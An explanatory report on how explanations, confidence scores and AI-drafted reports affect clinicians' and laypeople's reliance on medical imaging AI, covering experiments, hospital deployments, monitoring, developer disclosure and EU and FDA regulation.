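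Each version of the display had 30 participants, who together judged 300 answers to questions about everyday pictures. Adding the combined score to the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. They believed wrong answers 15.4 points less often and rejected right answers 5.3 points less often. These figures leave out "unsure" responses. Unlike the written explanations in the mole experiment, the score reduced both kinds of mistake, so it can't have worked just by making people more or less willing to agree.

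The participants were sighted people recruited online, and blind users may have better strategies for questioning a description. The score was much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones on photographs taken by blind people, partly because the answer key for those questions counts some valid answers as wrong. The score also depends on a second model, which may share the first one's errors.

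Chen and Iyer (2025), in *Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions*, tested their system with only 15 people, all blind or low-vision. It collects several descriptions of an image and shows where they differ. Participants were 4.9 times better at identifying unreliable claims than with a single description, and 14 of the 15 preferred the system. They also considered the descriptions less reliable in general. Some of that caution is healthy, but people who doubt everything will also flag many unreliable claims, so a larger study should count how many true claims participants reject.

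### Does expertise protect people?

AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* reports a study from Seoul National University Hospital, published in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers diagnosed 100 chest cases from X-rays and other scans with help from one of two models. GPT-5, which received only radiologists' written descriptions of the images, was right 76% of the time, while GPT-4o, which received the images themselves, was right 27% of the time. Much of GPT-5's success therefore depended on radiologists having already interpreted the scans.

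When the model gave a better rationale, readers rejected fewer correct suggestions but accepted more wrong ones. A better rationale had an odds ratio of 1.71 for accepting a wrong suggestion, which would raise a 40% acceptance rate to 53%. Greater expertise had an odds ratio of 0.54, which would lower the same 40% to 26%. In one case, a woman had a solitary fibrous tumor, but the model suggested a type of sarcoma with a rationale that scored 4 out of 5, and four of the five readers accepted it. In another, the model correctly identified a fungal infection, and three readers who had been wrong changed their minds.

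Nobody assigned good and bad rationales at random, so some of this association may have another cause. It is easier to write a good rationale for a wrong diagnosis that closely resembles the right one, and readers might have accepted that diagnosis even with a bad rationale.

Other evidence on expertise is mixed. Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care doctors, who had to name skin conditions without a list of options. According to MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, wrong advice did not mislead them, and they did best with the prediction alone. But without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so they had little accuracy to lose. Steady accuracy on the cases the AI got wrong doesn't show that they rejected its advice, because a doctor can replace one wrong diagnosis with another. Their task also differed from the laypeople's.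 Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* more cautiously describes an effect that shrinks sharply with clinical training but doesn't disappear.

Experts may also have less to gain. In an earlier experiment that Morton describes in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts*, annotated X-rays significantly improved the accuracy of internal medicine and emergency doctors. Radiologists' slight improvement was not significant, but they became more confident.

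Xu and colleagues found that both laypeople and doctors did worse on the cases the AI got wrong if they saw its suggestion before forming their own opinion. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which early suggestions improved doctors' accuracy and late ones hardly helped. These results are compatible if early suggestions have more influence, whether they are right or wrong. A hospital that wants doctors to catch a model's errors would be safer having them record their own opinion first.

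### Showing confidence

He and colleagues also relabeled the same quality scores as "AI confidence", and people did about as well as before, so the numbers mattered more than what they were supposed to mean. People also judged answers more accurately when the scores were better calibrated. Expected calibration error explained about 60% of the differences in accuracy between versions, although there were only a few versions.

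This suggests that a hospital should correct a model's confidence figures before displaying them. A "95%" that is too high gives a doctor a reason to accept an answer she might otherwise have checked.

People won't necessarily act on a good confidence figure. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, found that the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer. How much the confidence mattered depended on the quality of the explanation. The paper also cites a 2020 experiment in which medical AI improved diagnoses more when it displayed its confidence. In the Seoul study, higher model confidence was associated with better use of the model's advice (odds ratio 3.82), but the effect was weaker among experts.

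In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, each additional point of confidence people had in their own answer before seeing the AI's lowered their odds of adopting a conflicting AI answer by about 42%. This helps confident people keep a correct answer, but it also makes their errors harder to correct.

### Errors planted in draft reports

Most of these experiments involve one diagnosis at a time, but a radiologist who edits an AI's draft report must check many statements and notice what the draft leaves out. In *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024) ran a small pilot of this task with one radiologist and two trainees, who reported on 20 chest CT scans. GPT-4 generated the drafts from the original reports rather than from the scans, and added one to three deliberate errors in half the cases.

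The median time per report fell from 573 seconds with an ordinary template to 435 with a draft. An independent radiologist found about 8 clinically significant errors in the 30 reports that started from drafts and 11 in the 29 that started from templates, a difference that could easily be chance. This is mildly reassuring, since roughly 15 of the drafts contained at least one planted error. But the researchers counted the errors in the final reports and did not count how many of the planted ones survived. Three readers are far too few to rule out a serious increase in missed errors. Four of the seven authors, including a founder, work for a2z Radiology AI, which sells software in this field.

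The display may have made invented findings easier to catch than omitted ones. It highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, real or not, so an invented fluid collection would stand out, but a missed collapsed lung would leave nothing to highlight. A larger trial should therefore count the two kinds of error separately, and so should hospitals that already use such drafts with patients.

### Why the results differ

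*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) proposes that the results conflict because an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. If the explanation is "There is a visible lung edge near the second rib", a radiologist knows where to look, and if she finds no edge there, she has a reason to reject the answer. A blind person can't check for the edge, and a patient may not know what one looks like. The paper adds that most tasks don't allow easy verification, however good the explanation.

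The theory explains much of this evidence. Laypeople could confirm that a mole was asymmetrical, but couldn't tell whether the asymmetry meant cancer. In the study by He and colleagues, a second model did the checking for people who couldn't see the image. In Kayser and colleagues' experiment, a heatmap may have helped readers of the text by showing them where to check it. The theory explains the results with the biased classifier less well, because its heatmaps gave clinicians something to check and many followed the advice anyway. Being able to verify an answer is evidently not enough if people don't realize they should, or don't know what a marked region implies.

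How often the system errs explains much of the remaining difference in results. GPT-4 was more accurate than the radiologists it advised, and the mole classifier was more accurate than laypeople, so explanations that encouraged agreement raised average accuracy. The AI in Kayser and colleagues' study was right 70% of the time, and the gains and losses roughly canceled out. An explanation that helped in an experiment could do harm in a hospital with harder cases.

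A buyer who wants to know whether an explanation helps people catch errors should therefore look at the cases where the system was wrong. Experiments often include few of them. Each person in the mole experiment saw two wrong predictions, and GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning led to a wrong diagnosis in only four cases. A model that is right 98% of the time makes about 20 errors in 1,000 ordinary cases, so researchers will have to plant errors, as Acosta and colleagues did.

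### Helpful explanations and faithful ones

As Jacovi and Goldberg argued, an explanation can help people without being faithful to how a model reached its prediction. GPT-4V explained a separate classifier's predictions, so its explanations could not describe how the classifier had made them, but laypeople still did better on average with the explanations.

The biased pneumonia model shows the reverse. Researchers had trained it to respond to age, and its heatmaps marked signs of age, so they seem to have shown the real cause of its answers. The heatmaps still didn't protect clinicians from the model's errors, but a developer could have used them to reject the model before a trial, as Cinà and colleagues recommend.

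## Evidence from live use

In an experiment, researchers choose the cases and make sure the software works, but nobody controls these things on a busy night in a hospital. The mix of patients varies, hundreds of X-rays may be waiting, and the model may not receive a patient's earlier scans because another computer system is slow. Live use also lasts longer. Over months, new scanners or different patients can change how often the model errs, which is called drift. A radiologist who checks every sentence of the model's draft reports in the first week may also start to skim them after a thousand good ones.

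Researchers collect evidence from live use in several ways:

- In a randomized trial, chance decides which patients or doctors get the system. If there are enough of them, the groups should otherwise be alike, so a difference in results is probably due to the system.
- In a prospective cohort study, researchers plan in advance what to record, but doctors or managers decide who uses the system. Other differences between the groups can then look like effects of the system.
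- In silent running, or shadow mode, the system processes real cases but the people treating the patients don't see its output. This is safe, but it can't show how doctors would respond.
- Incident reports describe things that went wrong. They can reveal a failure that nobody had thought to test for, but not how common it is.

### Draft reports at Northwestern

One of the most detailed studies of live use is a prospective cohort study from Northwestern Medicine, which runs 12 hospitals in and around Chicago. Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues trained a small VLM on about 4.2 million of Northwestern's own X-ray exams (*Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, 2025). The model typically drafted a report in three seconds, using the X-ray, the reason for the exam and an earlier X-ray if there was one. From November 15, 2023, to April 24, 2024, some radiologists could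 open, check and edit these drafts in their usual software.

The researchers compared 11,980 X-rays that 22 radiologists reported with drafts against an equal number that the same radiologists had reported most recently before first using the model. Chest X-rays made up 82% of each set. The researchers also followed radiologists who never used the model, in case reporting had become faster for some other reason. Those radiologists' average time went from 184 to 194 seconds, which was not a significant change.

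With drafts, the average reporting time fell by 15.5%, from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds. The margin of error on the 29.4-second reduction was 21.5 seconds. Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which half had been written with drafts. They interpreted each X-ray themselves before scoring the report. Neither clinical accuracy (p = 0.41) nor text quality (p = 0.06) differed significantly. Radiologists later added corrections to 17 of the 11,980 reports written with drafts and 16 of those written without.

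The radiologists' edits amounted to 31% of the draft's word count in a typical chest report and 63% in a typical report on other parts of the body.

### What the comparison leaves open

Radiologists could decide whether to use each draft. If they ignored the draft for a complicated X-ray and dictated as usual, that case would drop out of the group with drafts. The earlier X-rays were consecutive, so they included the complicated ones. The analysis also left out radiologists who had used fewer than ten drafts, who may have found them unhelpful. Both the radiologists' choice of cases and this exclusion could exaggerate the time saved. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their study was not randomized and call for further experiments.

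The benefit also varied greatly between radiologists. According to the study's supplement, Huang and colleagues found that 7 of the 22 were slower on average with drafts. One radiologist, who saved 59 seconds on each of about 3,000 X-rays, accounts for roughly 79% of the total time saved. The busiest radiologist saved less than 3 seconds per X-ray. The overall effect remained significant when the researchers left out any one radiologist, but another department could easily see a much smaller gain. Even at Northwestern, the reported total of 63 hours saved works out to 19 seconds per X-ray. The 29-second estimate is probably higher because the statistical model gave chest X-rays and the less common other X-rays equal weight.

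Saving time can also mean checking less. In Mint's *Hospitals are a proving ground for what AI can do*, Samir Abboud, a radiologist who took part in the research, said an X-ray report used to take him at least 75 seconds and now takes about 45. He may have saved all that time on dictation, but reporting times can't show whether a radiologist spends less time looking at the image.

The review was too small to detect rare harm. Suppose drafts caused radiologists to miss one additional serious finding in every 1,000 reports. A sample of 400 reports would then have a 67% chance (0.999⁴⁰⁰) of containing no such miss. The count of corrections covers far more reports but includes only errors that somebody noticed.

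### Collapsed lungs flagged in silence

For the last 80 days of the study, Northwestern also ran a program that searched the model's drafts for unexpected collapsed lungs needing urgent attention, but doctors did not see its alerts. The program excluded patients with chest drains or recent chest surgery, so relying on the drain as a shortcut would not have helped the model find these cases.

The program screened 97,651 X-rays and flagged 78, about one a day. According to the radiologists' reports, 56 of the 78 showed a collapsed lung. The researchers also searched the radiologists' reports for cases that met the program's criteria and had led a radiologist to alert the medical team. The program had flagged 24 of the 33 they found, a sensitivity of 72.7%, but with so few cases the 95% interval runs from about 56% to 85%. Radiologists had described eight of the nine missed cases as small, suspected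 or uncertain. The specificity of 99.9% is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that never flagged anything would have scored 100%.

The alerts could have saved time, because they were typically ready within 24 seconds, while radiologists typically notified the medical team after 24.5 minutes. One patient went home from the emergency department after a preliminary reading missed a large collapsed lung, and the hospital called the patient back six hours later. An alert might have prevented this, but nobody knows how doctors would have responded to receiving one alert a day when more than a quarter of the alerts were false.

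Silent running also exposed a problem that a test on complete, stored records would have missed. The program flagged six patients whom its rules should have excluded, because data on their location in the hospital or their earlier scan reports arrived too late.

The radiologists' reports served as the answer key, so a collapsed lung that both the radiologist and the model missed would not count as an error. A silent test at Northwell Health, another American hospital network, allows a rough estimate of how much this can matter. A specialized algorithm from Aidoc, not a VLM, searched 3,856 brain scans for aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Russo reports in *AI catches aneurysms hiding in brain scans* that experts reviewed the scans on which the algorithm and the radiologist disagreed. The algorithm found 55 aneurysms that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists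 found 30 that it missed. The reported sensitivities, 84.6% for the algorithm and 71.8% for the radiologists, imply that both found the same 110 others.

Aneurysms that both missed are not in these figures. If the two made their mistakes independently, the expected number is:

55 × 30 / 110 = 15

Including those 15 would lower the sensitivities to about 79% and 67%. The real number is probably higher than 15, since very small aneurysms are hard for both to see.

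### Newer trials and deployments

*A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoided the Northwestern study's problem of selected cases. At three Chinese hospitals, two junior radiologists independently reported each of 296 patients' chest X-rays, one with an AI draft and one without. A senior radiologist then finalized the report. Drafts reduced the average time from 147.6 to 120.6 seconds, and experts' ratings of the junior radiologists' reports rose from 4.12 to 4.36 out of 5.

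Differences between the radiologists could still explain some of this. *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), an earlier preprint by the same team, describes a very similar study of 297 patients and six radiologists, randomly assigned three to each group. With so few radiologists, one naturally fast reader could noticeably change a group's average, however many patients took part. The preprint also reports that radiologists with drafts diagnosed pneumonia in 55.2% of patients, while those without drafts diagnosed it in 36.4% of the same patients. The researchers suggest that drafts gave junior radiologists the confidence to turn "possible" findings into definite ones. This is an improvement only if the extra patients had pneumonia, and confirming that would require an independent test, such as a CT scan.

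The AI-REPORT trial of draft reports for chest CT scans, also in China, has a stronger design. Syfrah's *Evaluating a Text-Prompt AI Assistant for Chest CT Scans (AI-REPORT Study)* (2026), a copy of the trial's registry entry, describes two stages. First, experienced radiologists report each old scan twice, once with a draft and once without, in random order and with a break in between. Then they use drafts for consecutive new scans in routine practice, which should keep them from leaving out difficult ones. Clinicians who don't know how each report was produced will compare AI drafts, radiologists' own reports and edited drafts.

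These clinicians will also rate the importance of each radiologist's edits from 1 to 5, where 5 means the edit prevented inappropriate or delayed treatment. The ratings will show how often a draft contained a dangerous error that the radiologist caught, but not how often the radiologist overlooked one. The study has no results yet, and the researchers expect to finish collecting the main data on December 31, 2026. Two of the four people directing or chairing the study work for United Imaging Intelligence, a medical AI company.

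DOUBLE-ACE, another study of chest CT drafts, will measure reporting time and report quality during regular shifts, according to Tundra Space's *A Multicenter Comparative Study Evaluating the Impact of an AI-Assisted Chest CT* (2026). Radiologists will work first without drafts and then with them, so any other change between the two periods could affect the comparison.

Results so far from larger deployments are mostly about speed. Northwestern has since introduced drafts for CT scans, and AuntMinnie's *Generative AI-assisted CT reads cut reporting time* gives an estimated saving of 5.7 minutes per report in early 2025. In *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* (2026), Mosaic reports efficiency gains of more than 27% on CT scans and 31% on X-rays. It counted only radiologists who had read at least 50 exams with drafts, which again leaves out anyone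 who stopped using them early. Mosaic also found that serious errors were no more common in its drafts than in radiologists' reports, but it tested this on old exams, so the comparison doesn't show how many errors remain in the reports that radiologists now sign.

Yesil (2026), in *AI Drafts Cut Radiology Report Errors*, reports that clinically significant discrepancies fell by 45% on CT scans and 31% on chest X-rays when clinicians used Aidoc's drafting software. But the article doesn't explain how the comparison worked or give the original rates, so a 45% reduction could mean a fall from 20% to 11% or from 2% to 1.1%.

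### What incident reports can show

Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026) counted at least 1,401 reports to the FDA between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the agency's list of AI products. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. One, from June 2025, alleged that Sonio Detect, which analyzes prenatal ultrasound images, was mislabeling parts of the fetus. The report didn't mention any harm, and the product's owner, Samsung Medison, said the report did not indicate a safety issue.

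Even a sharp rise in reports to a regulator is hard to interpret. TruDi is a navigation system that shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA received eight reports about it in roughly the three years before its maker added AI, and at least 100 afterwards. Some described serious injuries, but the reports don't establish whether AI contributed, and the current owner says there is no credible evidence that it did. If surgeons used TruDi about 12 times as often in the later period, the number of reports per operation would hardly have changed.

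The FDA cautions that such reports often lack detail, sometimes describe the same event twice and can't be used alone to assign blame. *A General Framework for Governing Marketed AI/ML Medical Devices*, which examined reports on about 950 devices, concludes that the reporting system is not sufficient to assess their safety. Missed diagnoses are especially unlikely to appear, because someone has to discover the disease later, go back to the old image, suspect the software and file a report. A blind person whose phone misreads a medicine label may never learn of the mistake, and a general chatbot is not normally a medical device anyway.

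### How many cases it takes to rule out a rare failure

A hospital may have seen no serious errors simply because it hasn't used a model for long. As in a stress test, dividing 3 by the number of error-free cases gives a 95% upper limit on the true error rate, p. The rule comes from setting the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and p ≈ 3/n when p is small

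Showing that serious errors occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases takes about 30,000 cases without a serious error. If one occurs, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

Someone also has to check those cases, because errors can go unnoticed if nobody looks for them. Mosaic's models draft more than 30,000 reports in a day, but at five minutes per case, an expert would need 2,500 hours to check 30,000. Errors may also cluster in one scanner's images or in repeated X-rays of one patient. If they do, the cases are not independent, and the hospital needs more of them.

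A program's miss rate can be measured only in patients who have the disease. To show that a program misses fewer than 1% of urgent collapsed lungs, it would have to be tested on about 300 patients who have one, without a miss. Northwestern found 33 such patients in 97,651 X-rays. At that rate, it would need to screen nearly 900,000 X-rays to find 300, which would take about two years.

### When the model changes

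The developer may well replace the model during those two years, and evidence about the old version doesn't automatically apply to the new one. For example, further training on more than 150,000 exams from the American imaging company SimonMed raised the share of lung nodules a VLM detected from 62.6% to 80.8%, but modestly lowered its specificity, which means more false alarms (SimonMed, 2026). The new version may be better overall, but a radiologist who had learned to search carefully for nodules the old one missed would now also need to be more skeptical of the nodules the new one reports.

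For a fixed question, a hospital can reduce the work by running the old and new versions on the same 30,000 stored cases. If the answers match in 98% of cases, the new version's error rate on those 30,000 can be at most 2 percentage points higher than the old one's. Experts can check the other 600 cases to see which version was right. But this can't show how doctors will respond to the new version, so the hospital still has to monitor what happens in use.

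### Monitoring without an answer key

Software can detect some signs of failure without knowing the right diagnosis, such as missing images, late records, a new type of scanner, or a sudden jump in the share of drafts that mention a collapsed lung. A gradual loss of accuracy is much harder to notice. At Northwestern's rate, there would be about 12 urgent collapsed lungs in an average month. If the program's sensitivity fell from 73% to 50%, it would find about six of them instead of nine, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

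A hospital sometimes learns later whether the model was right. A CT scan may confirm a collapsed lung the same day, while a cancer missed on an X-ray may not be found for a year or more. But doctors order more follow-up tests for patients with abnormal reports than for those with normal ones. A hospital that checks the model only against later tests will therefore find false alarms more easily than misses.

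Mosaic tracks how often radiologists keep or change the findings in a draft and how long they take to sign it, partly to detect overreliance. These figures are available immediately, but they are ambiguous. If radiologists make fewer edits, the drafts may have improved, or the radiologists may have stopped checking them.

A hospital can distinguish between these explanations by having a second radiologist read a random sample of images, including those with normal reports, without seeing the draft or the signed report. This method is slow to detect small changes. A department that handles 300 X-rays a day and rereads 1% of them would check about 1,100 a year. If the rate of serious errors doubled from 1% to 2%, the expected number in a year's sample would rise from 11 to 22, while across the department the errors would affect about 1,100 more patients a year.

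## What developers disclose and what the law requires

A hospital can reread a sample of its own X-rays, but only the developer knows what data went into a model and how earlier versions failed. Transparency means disclosing what outsiders need to judge a system, such as a table of its results on portable X-rays. A developer can publish that table without explaining why the model said "yes" about a particular patient. It can also provide a heatmap, which is meant to explain that one answer, without disclosing that the model does badly on portable X-rays in general.

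### What outsiders need to know

To check the other kinds of evidence about a system, an outsider needs at least the following:

- Intended use. Drafting reports for radiologists to check and telling emergency doctors whether a lung has collapsed call for different tests.
- Sources of the training data, and any overlap with the tests. A model that trained on a test's images or questions may score well from memory.
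- Results by subgroup, with the number of cases in each. If a model is right about 19 of 20 patients in a group, its true accuracy for that group could still be as low as 75%.
- Calibration on local cases. A developer can't measure this for every hospital, but it can say how it computes the confidence score and give hospitals access to it, so that they can test and correct it themselves.
- Known failures, and how often they occur.
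- Version history, including which version produced each published result.

### What one developer disclosed

The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* covers parts of this list well and barely covers others. In it, Harrison.ai describes its own product, a VLM that answers questions about X-rays and drafts reports on them. The company states clearly that no regulator has cleared the model for clinical use and that nobody should use it in patient care.

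Harrison.ai trained the model on about 6.5 million imaging exams. It doesn't name the hospitals that supplied them, and it withholds the model's architecture and details of how it prepared the data. Its main test of the model is a mock version of a British exam for radiologists. The company says it didn't use the exam's images in training, but outsiders can't check this.

*Harrison.ai releases Harrison.Rad 1.5* (2026), the company's launch announcement, says that the model passes a mock exam of 25 X-rays and that no other AI model the company evaluated does. The technical report covers 16 such exams. The basic model passed 8, as did its predecessor, and a version that can also consult other Harrison.ai models passed 10. Harrison.ai wrote the exams, estimated the pass marks and had a language model score the answers.

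Harrison.ai's report also gives the settings used for rival models, none of which passed any exam. The company turned off GPT-5.4's reasoning and limited Claude Opus 4.7 to 100 tokens per answer, compared with 300 for its own model. Both choices may have lowered the rivals' scores, an objection readers can raise only because the company published the settings. The choices probably don't explain the whole gap, since GPT-5.4 averaged 44.6 of 125 points and the best version of Harrison.ai's model averaged 74.8. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

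The results by body part and type of question include some unflattering ones. For example, GPT-5.4 was better at telling left from right (88.2% against 85.4%). But there are no results by age, sex, ethnicity or type of X-ray machine, and no figure for how often the model misses a collapsed lung.

Buyers would also have to check which version each number describes. The version that did best on the mock exam scored 46.6% on the company's largest internal test of free-text answers, where the basic model scored 66.6%. Some of the independent evidence in the report is about the predecessor. In a 2025 evaluation, reviewers found the predecessor's drafts clinically acceptable 65.4% of the time, compared with 79.6% for radiologists' reports.

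The model's confidence score combines three internal signals, one of which is how widely its attention is spread. Harrison.ai says the score isn't calibrated, and it gives a few examples rather than a measure of how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. In one example, the model's output describes a 3.5 cm lung mass, and when asked whether it is sure of the size, the model repeats the figure with about the same confidence. The company takes this as a sign that the certainty is genuine.

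Another example in the report shows why that doesn't follow. The researchers gave the model a synthetic chest X-ray with an apple in it. The model identified the apple as a breast prosthesis and stuck to that answer with high confidence when challenged. Harrison.ai deserves credit for publishing the failure. The company says its own system rejects inputs it recognizes as unlike the training data, but doesn't say how often this works.

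The evidence about heatmaps has a similar gap. On one chest X-ray dataset, the heatmap's main region fell 90.2% of the time on the area radiologists had marked, although only 61.2% of the answers were right. Harrison.ai concludes that the model uses the image and isn't rationalizing afterwards. But the report includes no comparison with average anatomy and no test that hides the marked region, and the earlier audits showed that both checks matter.

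The company ran one causal test inside the model. For each of 41 findings, it identified an associated pattern of activity and subtracted it, which lowered the score of the matching word every time. This is good evidence that the patterns affect the model's words, but it doesn't show that a heatmap marks what caused a particular answer.

Hospitals would have to read many such documents to compare products. GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) describes a study of 1,430 entries in the FDA's list of AI devices, 1,094 of them in radiology. The agency authorized 331 in 2025. Of the 740 companies, 502 had only one device on the list, so a buyer often can't judge a company by its earlier products. The study didn't examine the information on training data, subgroups or calibration in the devices' public documents.

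### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems, a category that can include AI in medical devices. It distinguishes providers, who develop or sell a system, from deployers, such as hospitals, who use it. Four articles are especially relevant:

- Article 13, in the European Commission's current text, requires providers to give deployers instructions that state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy and any known circumstances that could affect it. Results for particular groups and information about training and test data are required only "when appropriate", and information about explanation features only "where applicable".
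- Article 14, in the same text, requires a design that people can oversee. They must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias.
- Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy and robustness throughout a system's life, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *What Article 15 actually asks for*. Providers must state the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions.
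- Article 86, also in the Commission's text, gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them.

Articles 13, 14 and 86 don't mention calibration or require anyone to test whether an explanation is faithful. Article 14 also doesn't call for experiments on whether the people overseeing a system catch its errors. A provider could therefore seem to comply by publishing an accuracy figure, describing its heatmap and warning users about automation bias.

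A regulator could still interpret the AI Act more strictly. Article 13 requires that the instructions be correct and that deployers be able to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Reporting 95% confidence in answers that are right 70% of the time arguably breaks that rule, as does claiming that a heatmap shows the reason for an answer when hiding the marked region doesn't change the answer. Technical standards could settle such questions, but they are late. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal problems in Article 15's provisions on robustness.

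Hospitals can't yet rely on Articles 13 to 15. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. The duties now start on December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, such as hiring and credit decisions, and on August 2, 2028, for AI in products covered by Annex I, which include medical devices.

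Two other provisions could weaken the duties for medical VLMs. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law protects people equally well, and parts of Articles 13 to 15 may then not apply to those products. A system on the market before the duties start is also exempt from them until its design changes significantly. Developers update VLMs often, so many may soon lose this exemption, but it gives companies a reason to put off improvements.

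Article 86 of the EU AI Act would often not help a patient whose collapsed lung a VLM had missed. It covers only systems listed in Annex III, so AI in a medical device falls outside it unless the device also has a use on that list. Where the article applies, the deployer must explain the AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, which a hospital could do without knowing how the model reached its answer.

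The consumer organization BEUC (2026) argues that these explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. That is a sensible test, since someone told only that "an AI system assisted the doctor" has nothing to challenge. AlgoSoc expects the article to have limited practical effect, partly because EU data protection law already contains a similar right.

It is also unclear when the right begins. The Omnibus describes its postponement as covering Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86, which contains the right, is in Chapter IX. Most of the Act's other rules started on August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. But the right depends on the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk, and those rules are postponed.

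### The FDA's rules

In the United States, the FDA has not issued final guidance on generative AI. Its broader advice on AI in medical devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is a draft marked "not for implementation". The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, the lower of two priority levels. Even final guidance consists of nonbinding recommendations.

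The FDA has finished its guidance on planned changes. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a company can submit a "predetermined change control plan" with its application and later make the changes the plan covers without applying again each time. For example, a developer might plan to retrain a model on new X-rays and release it only if it passes specified tests. Other changes can still require a new application. For a hospital, the plan is useful only if the developer also announces each update, because a new version can make the hospital's calibration formula obsolete.

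The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026, describes how regulation might change. It contains 26 questions and creates no requirements, according to *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026). Its central idea is to assess risk by what the software does, from providing information to acting by itself, and by the consequences of relying on a wrong output (Covington, 2026).

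The paper also suggests assessing a device's competence somewhat like a doctor's. Developers would first test the device on benchmarks and then confirm the results in clinical settings, according to National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* lists possible tests, including whether the device recognizes emergencies, stays within its stated purpose and explains its uncertainty. The last test is the closest to a test of calibration, but a model's explanation of its uncertainty can be fluent and still wrong.

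Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards. This could bring useful devices to patients sooner, but the figures from Northwestern show that monitoring detects rare failures slowly.

The FDA assesses a product by its intended use and technology, so a company that builds a product on a general-purpose model can't automatically sell it for every purpose. For example, the clearance for DeepHealth's foundation-model software covers detecting and locating suspected abnormalities on chest X-rays, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). MedTech Dive reports that no medical device now on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way.

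In 2026, the FDA gave breakthrough designations to report-drafting VLMs for chest X-rays from Cognita, Aidoc and Harrison.ai. The head of the agency's digital health center has said that its goal is formal guidance on generative AI, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

### Assurance cases

A hospital that receives full disclosure must still decide whether to use the model. An assurance case connects the disclosed documents to that decision. It is a structured argument that breaks a claim about safety into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. It also states the assumptions, so that a critic can challenge a particular step. Engineers have long used such arguments for railways and nuclear plants.

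Suppose a regulator had cleared Harrison.Rad 1.5 and an emergency department wanted to show that its radiologists could use the drafts without missing more collapsed lungs than before. The case might begin like this:

| Supporting claim | What the technical report offers | What the hospital still needs |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses the X-ray | Heatmaps that usually mark the right area | Tests that remove or swap the X-ray, or hide the marked area |
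| It finds collapsed lungs in this department's patients | 79.0% accuracy on multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays | Results for about 300 patients with a collapsed lung, with portable X-rays counted separately |
| Its confidence shows which drafts need extra care | An uncalibrated score | A comparison of the score with right and wrong local answers |
| Radiologists catch its errors | An expectation that drafts in a familiar style make errors easier to spot | An experiment with planted errors, including omissions |
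| The hospital will notice if it gets worse | Comparisons with one earlier model | Notice of every update, and regular rereading of a random sample |

The table shows that good results in one row can't make up for a gap in another. When the developer updates the model, the hospital can also use the table to see which evidence was about the old version.

An argument with many parts can be weaker than any of its parts. If the main claim needs all five supporting claims to be true, and each has an independent 95% chance, the chance that all five are true is 0.95⁵, or 77%. The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may look harder for supporting evidence than for problems. Someone with no stake in the outcome should look for ways each claim could be false.

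### Objections to disclosure

More disclosure can make it harder to find what matters. Harrison.ai's report has 17 tables, and a doctor with a patient waiting won't read them. Article 13 requires instructions that are both concise and complete, which are difficult to write for a system that answers any question about any X-ray. Developers can reduce the problem by writing separate documents for different readers. The doctor might get one page saying what the model is for and when not to use it, while the hospital's technical staff get the full results.

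Companies also have trade secrets to protect. The FDA's discussion paper suggests that developers of foundation models could voluntarily give the agency information that it would keep confidential. In Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the lawyer Brigid DeCoursey Bondoc compares this to a maker of gel capsules that tells the FDA its ingredients without telling the drug company. This information could help the agency check whether a model had been trained on its test questions, but hospitals would still have to rely on the agency's findings.

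Developers have a much weaker case for keeping test results secret than for keeping a model's architecture secret. A competitor could learn something from the architecture of Harrison.ai's model, but not much from how often the model misses a collapsed lung in women over 70.

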